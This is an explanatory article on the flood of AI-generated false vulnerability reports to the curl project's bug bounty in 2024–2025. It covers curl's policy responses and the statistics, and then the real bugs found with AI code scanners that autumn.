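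The patch was easier to check. Sintonen called it a fake patch against "non-existent, imaginary code". A patch normally identifies the old and new versions of a file by strings that look random, but evilginx's strings, `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`, follow an obvious pattern. The patch's header also listed nine new lines, but only five followed. Git, the program that applies such patches, rejects a patch whose line counts are wrong. Nobody could have built the malicious server by following these instructions, so evilginx could not have seen the crash that way either.

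The claim also confused two versions of the protocol. Oku and Pardue's *Extensible Prioritization Scheme for HTTP* explains that dependencies between streams belonged to HTTP/2, which has since deprecated them. The newer scheme, which HTTP/3 uses, gives each response an urgency from 0 to 7 and a yes-or-no setting for whether the client can use it piece by piece. Neither value refers to another stream, so they cannot express a dependency loop. Clients also send these priority messages to servers, whereas evilginx had the server sending them to curl.

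Stenberg knew the subject well. His free book about the protocol, *HTTP/3 explained*, has a chapter called "Prioritization", which notes that the HTTP/2 approach proved too complicated. Even so, he told his 2026 audience that the report had looked legitimate, that he had been "a little bit inexperienced" and that he had wasted far too much time on it. The report was dated 4 May and was public by that afternoon, so he probably spent hours on it rather than days.

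According to Gooding, evilginx closed the report personally and marked it "not applicable". This avoided the usual loss of reputation points. The curl project published the report anyway.

### Did other projects pay?

Sintonen thought that evilginx sent such reports because they worked. He pointed to the account's public activity page on HackerOne, which appeared to show bounties from other organisations. He argued that many companies lack the staff to analyse a difficult report and find it cheaper to pay the bounty than to hire an expert. He thought evilginx had "miscalculated badly" by trying this on curl, whose developers could analyse the report themselves.

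A record of payments does not show that the paid reports were false, and Sintonen did not name one that was. But if he is right, that would also explain why the account that sent curl slop in December 2024 had a high reputation score.

Sintonen also told Socket that honest researchers would leave if bounties went to slop reports, and that organisations and donors would then abandon bug bounty programmes. Benjamin Piouffle, a software engineer at Open Collective, a platform for funding community projects, told Gooding that his organisation's inbox was "flooded with AI garbage". Open Collective could still filter the reports, he said, but might eventually have to accept only verified researchers, which would make it harder for beginners to enter the field.

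### The LinkedIn post

"I'm putting my foot down on this craziness," Stenberg wrote in the post, which Willison (2025) copied to his blog on 6 May. The disclosure rule of December 2024 became a compulsory question on the submission form: "Did you use an AI to find the problem or generate this submission?" Anyone who answered yes could expect a stream of follow-up questions asking for proof that actual intelligence was involved. *curl Takes Action Against AI Bug Reports* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Connor Jones of The Register, who wrote that the sender would have to supply this proof before the team spent time verifying the bug.

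This was an attempt to give some of the work back to the sender. It depends on asking for something that a chatbot cannot invent, or that the team can at least check quickly. An explanation is easy to invent, as evilginx's replies had shown again, but the team can check a script that is supposed to make curl crash by running it.

Stenberg's second measure was to immediately ban anyone whose report the team considered AI slop. Open Source Security's *Curl vs AI* (2025), a write-up of a podcast interview with him that month, describes a narrower rule, with bans only for people who passed off AI-generated reports as their own work. Under the LinkedIn version, someone who admitted using AI could still be banned for a worthless report.

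The write-up also describes curl's new guidelines on AI. People reporting vulnerabilities had to disclose any use of AI and make sure everything in the report was accurate. For proposed code changes, the project cared about the quality of the code, not which tool was used. People could use AI to translate their text as long as they said so, since the result might sound robotic.

In the post, Stenberg also wrote that curl had not yet received any valid security reports made with AI help. He could only know about cases where the sender had admitted to using AI or the team had noticed, so he could have missed someone who found a real flaw with a chatbot and described it in their own words. Still, there is no sign that he was wrong at the time, and the first large batch of real bugs found with AI reached curl only that autumn.

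### Six reports out of 32

Stenberg gave figures for the year so far in his email of 9 May:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 2 |
| Ordinary bug | 10 |
| AI slop | 6 |
| None of these | 14 |
| Total | 32 |

The confirmed rate was 6 percent, well below the 15 percent of earlier years, but with only 32 reports, one or two more vulnerabilities would have changed it a lot. Slop was clearly becoming more common. When the team first counted cases in December 2024, it found seven from about a year, and now it had six from a little over four months.

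But slop cannot account for the whole decline. For every report labelled as slop, more than two others were also not real. Stenberg suspected that AI had produced some of those others too, but wrote that it "isn't always easy to tell".

That uncertainty matters because the rule bans people on the team's judgement. According to Open Source Security, Stenberg was certain by then that he could recognise AI-written reports. Bad reports from humans were usually a few lines long and lacked context, while the AI-written ones were long, perfectly formatted and in flawless English. In his 2026 talk he added that AI-written reports capitalised the words in their titles, put three bullet points in every paragraph and were too polite, joking that no human had ever begun a report by apologising for finding a problem.

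The HTTP/3 report has the capitalised title, the length and the bullet points, but no apology, and a line near the end that begins "Prepared by" has no name after it. These signs are much easier to see after someone has shown that the report is false, and, as Stenberg had pointed out in January 2024, they are little help in judging whether a flaw is real.

### Asking people who can lie

The form's question had an obvious weakness because people could lie about using AI. Hasnain Lakhani, a software engineer at the data company Databricks, asked under Stenberg's post what would happen when they did, and wrote that it "seems like an arms race". *Curl Fights a Flood of AI-Generated Bug Reports From HackerOne* later reproduced his comment from the press coverage.

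The follow-up questions gave senders another reason to hide their AI use, because anyone who answered no could skip them. The extra work therefore fell mostly on honest senders, including those who had checked their findings carefully. Brockmeier reported that the question worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI.

After that, the team could learn almost nothing from a "no", though the question could still remind a careless but honest person to check the chatbot's answer. If a sender answered no and later revealed that they had used AI, the team also had firmer grounds for a ban than writing style.

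Stenberg wrote on 9 May that he was in contact with HackerOne and that the company took the problem seriously and said it was working on improvements. A week later Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder and head of technology, stated the company's position, which The New Stack reported. HackerOne preferred to judge reports by their content. Its code of conduct allowed people to use AI to help write reports, but the company would treat invented vulnerabilities, vague or incorrect technical content and other "low-effort noise" as spam and act against the senders.

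This avoids the problem of proving who or what wrote a report, but it doesn't reduce the work of finding out that a report is false. A member of curl's security team still had to do that before HackerOne could treat the report as spam.

HackerOne's *Welcome, Hackbots*, which covers automated systems that search for flaws, requires human experts to investigate and confirm every potential vulnerability before submitting it. HackerOne said in *Navigating the AI Wave* that it had updated its code of conduct for AI-assisted research but avoided any "sharp, reactive change".

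Other projects adopted similar rules. The developers of Django, a Python framework for building websites, ask anyone reporting a flaw to say which AI tools they used and what for. In their policy, which Willison quoted in July 2025, they also tell senders to verify that the flaw is reproducible and to avoid fabricated code and placeholder text. If a report looks like unverified AI output, the developers close it without replying. GitHub doesn't ask about AI in the same way, but its *Raising the bar* tells researchers to validate their results whatever tool they used, and to show that an attack works instead of writing that it could.

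A sender can ignore these duties as easily as lie on a form, but the team can tell from the report itself whether the sender complied. evilginx's patch would have failed this check as soon as someone tried to apply it. However, an honest researcher's script can also fail on someone else's computer, so a team that closes every report at the first error will reject some valid ones.

### Was it a denial-of-service attack?

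Stenberg wrote that curl was "effectively being DDoSed" and that he would charge the senders of AI-generated bug reports for the wasted time if he could. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send a server so many requests, or such demanding ones, that it can no longer serve its real users. Blocking any single machine does little good because the others keep sending requests.

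The comparison to a DDoS attack fits the imbalance of effort that Stenberg had complained about since January 2024. He estimated that the team spent several hours on each report, though nobody measured this. In *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, a 2026 interview with the analyst Kate Holterhoff, he said the old balance between the two sides was "off now". The comparison also fits because slop came from many accounts, so banning one sender did not stop the next.

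The number of reports, however, was small. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that curl received about two security reports a week in the first half of 2025, of which about one every three weeks was labelled slop. curl's website handles more than 4,000 requests a second. Even if each of the six slop reports had taken ten hours, the work would have totalled a little over three hours a week for a team of seven.

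Those hours came from a few experts who knew the code well enough to refute a convincing claim, and most of them worked on curl in their spare time. Their attention ran short, so the closest technical equivalent is an attack that ties up a server with a few very demanding requests. The curl team also had to read every report, because twelve of the 32 described a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. A network operator, by contrast, can discard suspicious traffic in bulk and accept that a few real visitors will have to try again.

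"Attack" also implies that the senders meant to do harm. If Sintonen was right, evilginx may have been trying to get money for a false report. But Stenberg later said that many senders believe they have found a real problem, because they think a chatbot can find one and AI companies' marketing encourages them to think so. In his email of 9 May he wrote that the issue was "not actually about AI" but about how little effort it took to send something that took so much effort to dismiss.

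### How researchers took up the phrase

Afroz, Miller and colleagues took up the comparison in a 2026 academic paper, *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. They used "AI-DDoS" for plausible but poor AI-generated contributions that overwhelm a project's capacity to handle them. They first collected complaints from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for open-source mentors. The most common complaint was about the number of submissions.

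They then examined more than two million pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and bug reports from 294 widely used projects. They used a statistical model to estimate how each measure would have changed in 2025 if earlier trends had continued. The projects received more pull requests than before but accepted a smaller share of them. The acceptance rate for one-time contributors was 18 percent below the model's estimate.

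This is evidence of a more literal flood than the one curl experienced in May 2025, but it concerns code changes, not confidential security reports. The comparison with earlier trends also cannot show how much of the drop was due to AI, because maintainers who had become suspicious of newcomers may have rejected contributions they would previously have accepted.

Afroz and colleagues also surveyed 229 people who work on open-source software about possible remedies. They concluded that projects tend to choose low-effort defences, such as restricting who may contribute. These restrictions save reviewers' time in the short run but can keep out the newcomers a project needs to replace its maintainers.

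Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*. They instead described slop as a tragedy of the commons, in which people acting in their own interest use up something everybody depends on. Here the shared resource is reviewers' time and trust. A developer who submits unchecked AI output saves time, and the reviewer has to do the checking. Because they searched for discussions containing the phrase "AI slop", their sample consists largely of people who already saw a problem and cannot show how common that view is among developers.

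The DDoS comparison implies an attacker, but a commons can be overused by people who mean no harm. Baltes and colleagues draw the same distinction between spam, which serves a commercial or criminal purpose, and slop, which a person can send in good faith. Bans make sense against someone who invents crash data for money, but they make less sense against a beginner who trusted a chatbot and might have checked its answer if someone had explained how.

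## July 2025: "Death by a thousand slops" and the cost of a false report

Stenberg published *Death by a thousand slops* on 14 July 2025, ten weeks after curl introduced the question on the submission form and the instant bans. These measures had not slowed the reports. He wrote that about 20 percent of submissions so far that year were AI slop, and only about 5 percent had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. He also saw more "human slop", bad reports with no clear sign of AI. He had long considered the bounty a success because it had brought in 81 real vulnerabilities for a little over 90,000 USD, but he now asked publicly whether curl should stop paying for reports.

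In the post, Stenberg also estimates how many people read each report and for how long, which is enough to calculate roughly how much time the team spent reading reports for each real vulnerability.

### Most of the bad reports were not labelled slop

Two and a half weeks later, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2025*, gave exact counts for the year. They look different beside the figures he had published in January 2024, before AI-written reports were common:

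| Outcome | April 2019 to January 2024 | January to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 64 (15.4%) | 5 (7.2%) |
| Ordinary bug | 77 (18.6%) | 18 (26.1%) |
| Neither, labelled AI slop | no label yet | 15 (21.7%) |
| Neither, closed as not applicable | 274 (66.0%) | 31 (44.9%) |
| Total | 415 | 69 |

The 5 percent figure from early July is compatible with the 7.2 percent figure from 1 August. At two reports a week, curl had received between 50 and 60 by early July, so 5 percent means about three vulnerabilities, and a couple more by 1 August would explain the rise. The fall from 15.4 percent is harder to explain by chance. At the old rate, 69 reports would have contained ten or eleven vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce five or fewer only about one time in thirty.

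Reports labelled as slop explain only part of that fall. The team closed 46 reports that described neither a vulnerability nor a bug, and labelled 15 of them as slop. Without those 15, five out of 54 reports would have described real vulnerabilities. That rate, 9.3 percent, is still well below the old one.

More surprisingly, the share of worthless reports hardly changed, from 66.0 percent before 2024 to 66.7 percent in 2025. The confirmed rate fell because a larger share of the useful reports described ordinary bugs, and AI slop cannot have caused that. The match is partly luck, because the pre-2024 category also included some reports that were not quite bugs and the 2025 figure is based on only 69 reports. Still, the halved confirmed rate does not by itself prove that AI had flooded curl with worthless reports, since they made up about the same share before.

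curl received about 1.7 reports a week before 2024, and 3.1 a week in the twelve weeks between Stenberg's counts of 9 May and 1 August 2025. Worthless reports, which the team had to refute, rose from 1.1 a week to 2.2. If Stenberg was right that the new ones were more convincing, each also took longer to refute.

The slop label probably missed some AI-written reports. In the week before the post, the team received six reports and closed them all as not applicable, but labelled only one as slop, according to *[Daniel's week] July 11, 2025*. The one that Stenberg thought had raised the most eyebrows was about curl being able to read any file through a `file://` address. Such addresses exist to read files on the user's own computer, so the report described intended behaviour. The team didn't label it as slop, but Stenberg's public slop list later gained a report with nearly the same title. The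 team may have had good reasons to treat the two differently, but the titles don't show them.

For a talk in early 2026, Stenberg estimated that 30 to 70 percent of submissions were slop and added that the exact rate was hard to assess. Applied to the 69 reports, that range would mean between 21 and 48 were slop. The upper figure is slightly more than the total number of worthless reports, so it is too high for this period at least. The lower figure is believable and would mean that the team had missed six slop reports.

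Some of the other reports could have been written without AI. Another of the six that week was a complaint that curl had a security problem because it still allowed TLS 1.0, an outdated version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Stenberg disagreed, but he thought it might be time for curl to require at least version 1.2 by default, and he started work on the change. The report counts as a failure in the statistics, although it led to an improvement.

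### The list of 21 reports

Stenberg ended the July post with his slop list, which then had 21 entries. The list begins with the Bard report of October 2023 and includes the WebSocket report, napol-webug's report and the HTTP/3 report.

Eleven of the 21 titles allege memory errors: six a buffer overflow, two a use-after-free, two a memory leak and one a "double free", in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice. These are standard risks of programming in C, so a chatbot could guess them without any information about curl except its programming language. Four other titles name attacks on web traffic, such as request smuggling, where an attacker exploits a disagreement between two servers about where one request ends and the next begins. The remaining six are more varied, with one alleging weak cryptography and another a "path traversal", in which an attacker reaches files outside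 the intended folder.

One of the alleged buffer overflows is in a server that the curl developers use only for their own tests, so even a real overflow there would not have affected curl users.

A summary of a later talk by Stenberg, in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, lists made-up function names and false alarms about common C functions such as `strcpy`. The fourth entry on the list, "Buffer overflow in strcpy", is an example of the latter. Readers of the forum Hacker News explained its flaws on the day of the July post, in a discussion that the site frontpage has copied. The sender had combined a textbook explanation of buffer overflows with search results showing that curl used `strcpy`, and had added a program meant to demonstrate the attack. The program never called any curl code, or even `strcpy`. It opened a command prompt, which can look like the result of a successful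 attack, but it would have done the same on a computer without curl. When the team asked for evidence, the sender pointed to this program.

The same readers found an instruction to a chatbot in the discussion under the TELNET report, number 18 on the list. The sender had pasted "hey chat, give this in a nice way so I reply on hackerone" after a technical paragraph about a length check.

Such traces make the case against the sender easy to prove, but they don't speed up checking the report much. The TELNET sender argued that curl measured a piece of text and then added two characters to it before copying it. Programmers do make that mistake, so somebody had to read the code to see whether curl's programmers had made it.

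### What each report cost

Stenberg encouraged the other six members of the security team to join in on each report so that the team would judge it correctly. As a result, he wrote, every report occupied three or four people, perhaps for 30 minutes, sometimes for "an hour or three". That is about 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report.

The time spent per real vulnerability also includes the time spent on reports that turn out to be false. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) gives a general model for this, which divides the total cost of producing and checking a batch of reports by the number that are confirmed. At curl, the senders produced the reports and the team checked them. If *h* is the checking time per report in hours and *p* is the confirmed rate, then *N* reports take *N* × *h* hours to check and yield *N* × *p* vulnerabilities, so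 each vulnerability takes the team *h* / *p* hours.

| Confirmed rate | Reports per vulnerability | At 1.5 hours a report | At 12 hours a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | 10 hours | 80 hours |
| 7.2% | 13.8 | 21 hours | 166 hours |
| 5% | 20 | 30 hours | 240 hours |

When the confirmed rate fell from 15 to 5 percent, the review time per real finding tripled, even if no single report took longer than before.

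The figures on the right are extremes. They are based on four people spending three hours on every report, but a member could refute some reports in minutes, and Stenberg gave three hours as the most that a report sometimes took. The year's total would also have been impossible. At 12 hours each, 69 reports add up to 828 person-hours, or 27 a week. Only Stenberg worked on curl full time, and he wrote that the other six members might each have three hours a week for it, or 18 hours in total. At 1.5 hours each, the reports would have taken between three and four hours a week. In his 2026 interview with Holterhoff, Stenberg spoke of "a couple of hours" of work for each slop report, which is close to the low end. At a confirmed rate of 5 percent, that would mean about 40 hours of work per vulnerability.

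Nobody kept a log, so all of this depends on one person's impression, and he was fed up when he wrote it down. The calculation also attributes all the effort to the vulnerabilities, although the same work gave the team 18 ordinary bugs.

Some good reports also took a lot of time. On the first weekend of August, someone reported a problem that reliably appeared only when curl ran several hundred transfers at once. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2025*, wrote that he spent several hours of his Sunday finding the cause, a mistake in the data structure that curl uses to keep track of which transfer will time out next. The team then discussed for a few more days whether an attacker could exploit it, and concluded that it was not a vulnerability. The report led to two bug fixes in curl, but it counts as unconfirmed in the confirmed rate, as does the one from the sender who wrote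 "hey chat".

The programme had paid an average of about 1,100 USD per vulnerability. At the low estimate of 30 hours of checking per vulnerability, the checking cost more than the reward if a curl developer's time was worth more than about 37 USD an hour. Nobody was paying the volunteers for this work.

Stenberg worried less about himself than about volunteers. He already spent "an insane amount of time" on curl, and losing three hours still left him time for other things. For a volunteer with three hours a week, one difficult false report could use up the whole week's contribution. Besides the lost time, he mentioned the "emotional toll" of dealing with such "mind-numbing stupidities".

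Letting one person close a report alone would have saved the team time, but the extra readers protected it against dismissing a real flaw by mistake. A maintainer tired from refuting several false reports in a row is more likely to make that mistake.

### "Times eight the last week alone"

Directly after the passage about hours and the emotional toll, the post adds on a separate line, "Times eight the last week alone." Later accounts turned this into an eightfold rise. Pinggy's company blog post *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) gives curl's average as two reports a week, "with spam spikes hitting eight times that in a single week", which would be sixteen reports.

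The sentence more naturally means that eight reports had just come in and the team had spent the usual effort on each. This fits Stenberg's weekly email, in which he counted six reports for the week on the evening of Friday 11 July. The post appeared the following Monday, so two more reports over the weekend would make eight. The slop list did grow from 20 entries to 21 between the email and the post. A total of sixteen would require ten more reports over the weekend, and he would surely have mentioned that.

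Curl received eight reports in one week, about four times the average of two. By Stenberg's estimate, handling them took between 12 and 96 person-hours. A volunteer who spent only half an hour reading each one would have needed four hours, more than Stenberg's example of the time a volunteer might have for curl in a week.

### Why reputation scores and bans failed

Stenberg wrote that losing reputation points was a mild threat to experienced HackerOne users but meant little to new ones, who "can just create a new account next week". He called bans "a rather toothless threat" for the same reason. He also wrote that even if one sender leaves, "there are a thousand more".

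Penalties and bans work on people who come back under the same name. *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*, which HackerOne published some years earlier, reported that a tenth of the users had sent half of the invalid reports on its platform. Penalties and bans can achieve a lot against a group like that. They would probably achieve less against the strangers Stenberg was describing, many of whom might only ever send curl one report.

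On curl's mailing list in August, Patrick Monnerat suggested accepting reports only from people with a clearly positive reputation. Stenberg (2025) replied that he would like to try this, but that "HackerOne has no such setting" and that the company did not seem very willing to work with curl on the problem. The team could have immediately closed reports from people whose reputation scores were too low, but he thought that would be disrespectful to the people who wrote them.

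He seems to have been wrong about the setting, or at least thinking of a different score. HackerOne lets programmes require a minimum "signal", which its *Signal and Impact* defines as a user's average reputation per report. Someone with one valid report, which earns seven points, and one closed as not applicable, which loses five, has a signal of 1. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, which describes the system as of late 2026, calls a minimum of zero the "long-standing default" for most programmes, and curl may have had it switched on.

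It would not have solved the problem Stenberg described. Users below the minimum can still send a few "trial reports", because HackerOne wants newcomers to be able to take part. The current limit is three, shared between all programmes whose minimum the user does not meet, with a 90-day pause after the third, according to HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions*. A user can get three more by opening a new account.

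The developers of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs on servers, tried the setting in January 2026. After receiving over 30 reports in a month, more than they could handle, they announced in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) that they would require a signal of 1. At first, new users could still send reports. In February the number of reports rose to 4.6 times its earlier level, according to *OpenJS Security Update Q2 2026* (2026) from the OpenJS Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts the project. On 19 February the developers blocked new users too and told them to get in touch through a chat service. The developers still received 65 reports in March.

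The foundation attributes the rise to new AI scanning tools, so reports might have risen even more without the minimum. Still, Node.js's experience gives little reason to think a minimum would have solved curl's problem.

HackerOne dealt with the new accounts more directly in the third quarter of 2026. It wrote that November that it had begun requiring proof of identity from anyone reporting to a programme that pays, so a banned user would need someone else's identity documents to return. curl had stopped paying for reports before the requirement began.

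In July 2025 Stenberg did not know exactly what he wanted from HackerOne, but he asked for "more tools and knobs to tweak" and said curl needed them if it was to stay. He also contacted the company again. By August he was considering GitHub instead. He told Monnerat that people tend to keep their GitHub accounts for longer, so a ban there might hurt slightly more, but that he was perhaps too optimistic.

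### Charging a fee

Many people told Stenberg to charge a fee for submitting a report and refund it if the report was proper. He agreed that this would probably slow the senders down significantly.

A low-severity vulnerability earned about 500 USD. If one in twenty of a sender's reports was real, which was curl's average that spring, the sender could expect about 25 USD per report. A deposit of about 26 USD would cancel that out if the project kept it whenever a report was not a real vulnerability. Someone who forwarded unchecked chatbot answers would be right much less often, so a far smaller deposit would make them lose money on average. The deposit would barely reduce the earnings of a researcher who was right half the time.

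Deciding who gets the money back is difficult. Obenour (2025), who proposed an up-front bond on curl's mailing list on the day of the July post, had reported several security issues that turned out not to be, usually because of a legitimate disagreement. If the bond were returned only for real security issues, Obenour would have lost it each time. A Hacker News reader wanted to return the deposit for everything except AI slop, including honest mistakes. Under that rule, 15 of the 69 senders would have lost their money, while the 31 who had sent the other worthless reports would have got it back. The team would also have had to justify its guesses about chatbot use to people who had paid a deposit.

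Stenberg's objections were more basic. He thought a fee was "rather hostile" for a project that wanted to be as open as possible. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting one, and "managing money is painful". He still held this view when the bounty ended. His slides for a talk in early 2026 list wanting to remain "approachable and open" and to let everyone report issues as limits on what curl could do. Brockmeier reported that Stenberg told an audience member at the talk that every way of limiting reports unfortunately makes it harder to report anything.

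These objections are strongest for the person the curl team most needs to hear from, someone who finds a serious flaw by accident, does not want a reward and will not pay a deposit to report it. The team could have required a deposit only from people who wanted a reward, but it would still have had to read the free reports from everyone else.

### Ending the rewards, or waiting

Stenberg wrote that without rewards, people would be much less interested in asking an AI random questions in the hope of earning something. A critical flaw could earn up to 10,000 USD, according to Brockmeier. Stenberg called this reward a "pipe dream" and thought it was why every reporter claimed to have found a critical flaw.

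Ending the rewards would also drive away some professional researchers, whose work Stenberg valued. He wondered whether this was "a hit we can/must take". The money had helped bring in 81 real vulnerabilities, and nobody could say how many would have been reported for free.

He was also not confident that removing the reward would work, because people who sincerely believed they were helping had a reason to send reports without one.

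On 14 July, Stenberg (2025) told the mailing list that the team had talked briefly that day and had "more or less agreed to hold off a bit". He said there would be no point in staying on HackerOne if they ended the bounty. In the blog post, he said he wanted to use the rest of 2025 to evaluate and think while the programme carried on as before. On 1 August he said more firmly that, unless the rate of slop went down, the project would consider dropping the bounty completely later in the year.

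Less than two weeks later he saw no improvement and wrote of "a rather intense flood of rubbish". In *A future off HackerOne?*, a message to the mailing list on 12 August, he proposed changing one thing at a time. curl would first move its reports to GitHub, perhaps in September, and keep the bounty if the Internet Bug Bounty agreed. If that did not help enough, the project would stop paying bounties, at least temporarily, to see whether the money made a difference. "I suspect that it won't change things much," he wrote. After that he would consider adding "friction", such as a contract or the deposit he had called hostile a month earlier.

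This order made sense as an experiment, because changing the platform and the money together would make it hard to tell which change had mattered. It also put the step he had least faith in before the one he expected to work but disliked.

On 16 August Stenberg gave the keynote, titled "AI slop attacks on the curl project", at FrOSCon, an open-source conference in Bonn. According to the programme, the talk would give examples from curl and explain how such reports create "a DDoS on projects". Stenberg wrote afterwards that the room's few hundred seats were all taken and that more people sat on the stairs and stood along the walls. He took the good questions as a sign that the subject was timely and "maybe even urgent".

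That same week, after more than thirty false alarms in a row, curl received a report of a real, low-severity vulnerability. If reports had still been confirmed at the pre-2024 rate, the chance of thirty consecutive false alarms would have been less than one in a hundred. In *[Daniel's week] August 17, 2025*, Stenberg wrote that he thought an AI had been involved in finding the flaw. If so, it was the first real security problem anyone had found in curl with AI.

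## Autumn 2025: AI-assisted reports that found real bugs

Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to look for vulnerabilities, found the low-severity flaw that ended curl's long run of false alarms in August, according to Stenberg's blog post of 10 October 2025, *A new breed of analyzers*. In May he had said that no valid AI-assisted report existed. By mid-October the curl developers had fixed more than a hundred bugs found with AI, most of them from lists sent by the security researcher Joshua Rogers.

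### Joshua Rogers and the Kerberos report

Rogers, an Australian with 15 years in computer security, was trying out AI code scanners for his employer and ran them on several open-source programs. In *AI slop?*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, he said that he had hesitated to write to curl. He could see the bugs in the code, but he feared a "0.001% chance" that he was wrong and would end up in Stenberg's "hall of shame", the public slop list.

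On 16 September he reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for logging in to file servers with Kerberos, a login system common in company networks. Stenberg wrote in *Bye bye Kerberos FTP* (2025) that the report had "accurately identified" the problem, which a malicious server might have exploited. While the two men worked on it, they found that another bug had kept the feature from working since 2024. This meant an attacker could not reach the overflow, so it did not receive a CVE, which Stenberg put down to "sheer luck". Nobody had complained that the feature was broken, and the developers deleted it.

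Rogers checked his early findings himself and sent fixes with them. After Rogers had reported about fifteen bugs in unrelated parts of the program, Stenberg asked him where they were coming from. Rogers told the podcaster Bressers (2025) that once he explained, Stenberg asked for all the raw results to triage himself. The first list contained over two hundred possible problems.

In a Mastodon post in September, Stenberg called the AI-assisted results "actually truly awesome findings". He had already made 22 fixes, most of them for small bugs, and thought the list might contain "one or two actual security flaws". Willison reproduced the post in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*.

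### How the scanners work

Most of the bugs came from ZeroPath, a commercial scanner. Its makers have outlined their method in a blog post, and Rogers, in *Hacking with AI SASTs*, described how such products in general seem to work. (SAST stands for static application security testing, which means looking for flaws in a program's source code without running it.)

The scanner first reads all the source code and builds an index, so that it can later look up any function and everything that calls it. Some products also try to work out what the program is for, so that they don't report intended behavior as a bug, such as fetching web pages in a program designed to do that.

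The scanner then collects suspicious places in the code. Some come from older analysis tools on very loose settings, which produce many false alarms. Others come from asking a language model, one function at a time, whether anything in the code could be wrong. For each suspicious place, the scanner follows the data through the program and reads the other functions involved. The last stage is meant to remove duplicates and false alarms, such as a dangerous-looking line that an earlier check makes safe.

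Users can give the scanner instructions in plain English. Rogers had most success when he asked it to look for ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities, and to work out what the programmer had intended and report any code that did something else. He also ran each scan several times because results varied between runs.

Older analysers search mainly for kinds of mistakes defined in advance. Rogers, in *Retrospective*, compared them to spell-checkers and the new ones to grammar checkers, which use context. curl's developers already ran five of the older analysers, along with automated tests that feed the program random data, and fixed everything they reported.

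Those analysers are also limited because they need a built version of curl, and each build includes only some of the code, depending on the operating system and the libraries the builder chooses. There are too many combinations to check them all. The AI scanners read all the source code without building it, which Stenberg thought was one of the main reasons they found so much. Many of the bugs were in old or rarely used features that other tools had hardly examined, so the long lists do not mean that the code most people rely on was full of mistakes.

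Pasting code into a chatbot skips most of these steps. The user who sent reports to twelve GitHub projects in December 2024 had given ChatGPT only some code, and nobody checked the answer. A scanner can look up the rest of the program and has a separate stage for filtering out false positives.

Rogers also used ChatGPT, but to check the scanner's findings. He gave it the description of a bug and the relevant files, asked whether the bug was real, and told it to request searches of the code if it needed more information.

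The scanners still made many mistakes. ZeroPath misread macros, a kind of shorthand in C, and often reported the same problem twice. Rogers found the severity ratings close to random. Another scanner he tried, Amplify, produced almost nothing but false alarms. None of them found an endless loop that he already knew about in a popular image library, even after he wrote a rule describing that type of bug.

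### Three of the bugs

One bug was a memory leak in another part of curl's Kerberos code. During login, curl decodes a message from the server and checks that the result is exactly four bytes long. If it wasn't, the function returned an error before reaching the line that released the memory holding the message. A hostile server could send bad messages repeatedly until the memory filled up. The mistake had been there for over a decade. curl's tests look for leaks, but they can only find one if they trigger it, which here meant imitating a server that sends a message of the wrong length.

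Another bug was in curl's support for TFTP, a simple protocol for transferring files. Under the TFTP standard, once the server has chosen a port (a numbered channel on its machine) for a transfer, the client must ignore packets from anywhere else. curl instead updated the server's address every time a packet arrived. An attacker on the same network could send a packet with the right block number, and curl would save its contents as part of the file and continue the transfer with the attacker. The code looks correct to a reader who doesn't know the port rule. Rogers was amazed that the scanner had applied the rule, since as far as he could tell none of the scanners could look things up online. The language model had probably learned it from its training data.

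The third was a single line in the code that chooses a login method. The comment above it read "Remove the offending mechanism from the supported list", but the line used exclusive or, which removes a method that is on the list but adds one that is not. The code is valid C, and the mistake is apparent only from the comment.

Stenberg noted that an outdated comment could cause the scanners to report a bug in correct code.

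### From 22 fixes to 809 issues

The published numbers differ because they come from different weeks and cover different lists.

| When (2025) | Possible issues received | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| September, Stenberg's Mastodon post | First list, over 200 | 22 so far |
| 10 October, first list finished | Over 200 | About 50 (25%) |
| 17 October, all lists finished | 809 | About 15%, or roughly 120 |

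Stenberg and another curl developer, Stefan Eissing, thought they were done after the first list. Rogers then sent a second with 47 entries and a third with 158. Stanislav Fort, co-founder of Aisle, a security company that had built its own AI system, sent about twenty more. On 10 October Stenberg put the total at over four hundred. A week later, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, gave a combined total of 809 for ZeroPath and Aisle. He did not explain why the total had nearly doubled, but he had expected more lists.

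If the first list produced about 50 of the roughly 120 fixes, then the other six hundred entries produced about 70, a rate of 12 percent, or half that of the first list. Stenberg thought the easy fixes were mostly done and wrote of "a diminishing return".

In a 21 October article promoting its product, ZeroPath (2025) claimed nearly 170 fixes. This figure is higher than Stenberg's but does not contradict it, because fixing had continued since his count and ZeroPath included 20 code changes that Rogers had submitted himself, which may not have been on the lists.

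Only some of the 85 percent that led to no fix were false. Rogers wrote that, by Stenberg's account, about 20 percent of ZeroPath's findings were false. If that held for all 809, around 160 were false and more than 500 were neither false nor fixed. Stenberg described many of the rejected entries on the first list as minor issues that weren't worth changing or that the developers "didn't quite agree with".

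### How many were vulnerabilities

Very few of the findings were vulnerabilities. Stenberg did not say how many of the 809 were, and in his October posts he named no CVE from Rogers's lists. The Kerberos overflow came closest to being one.

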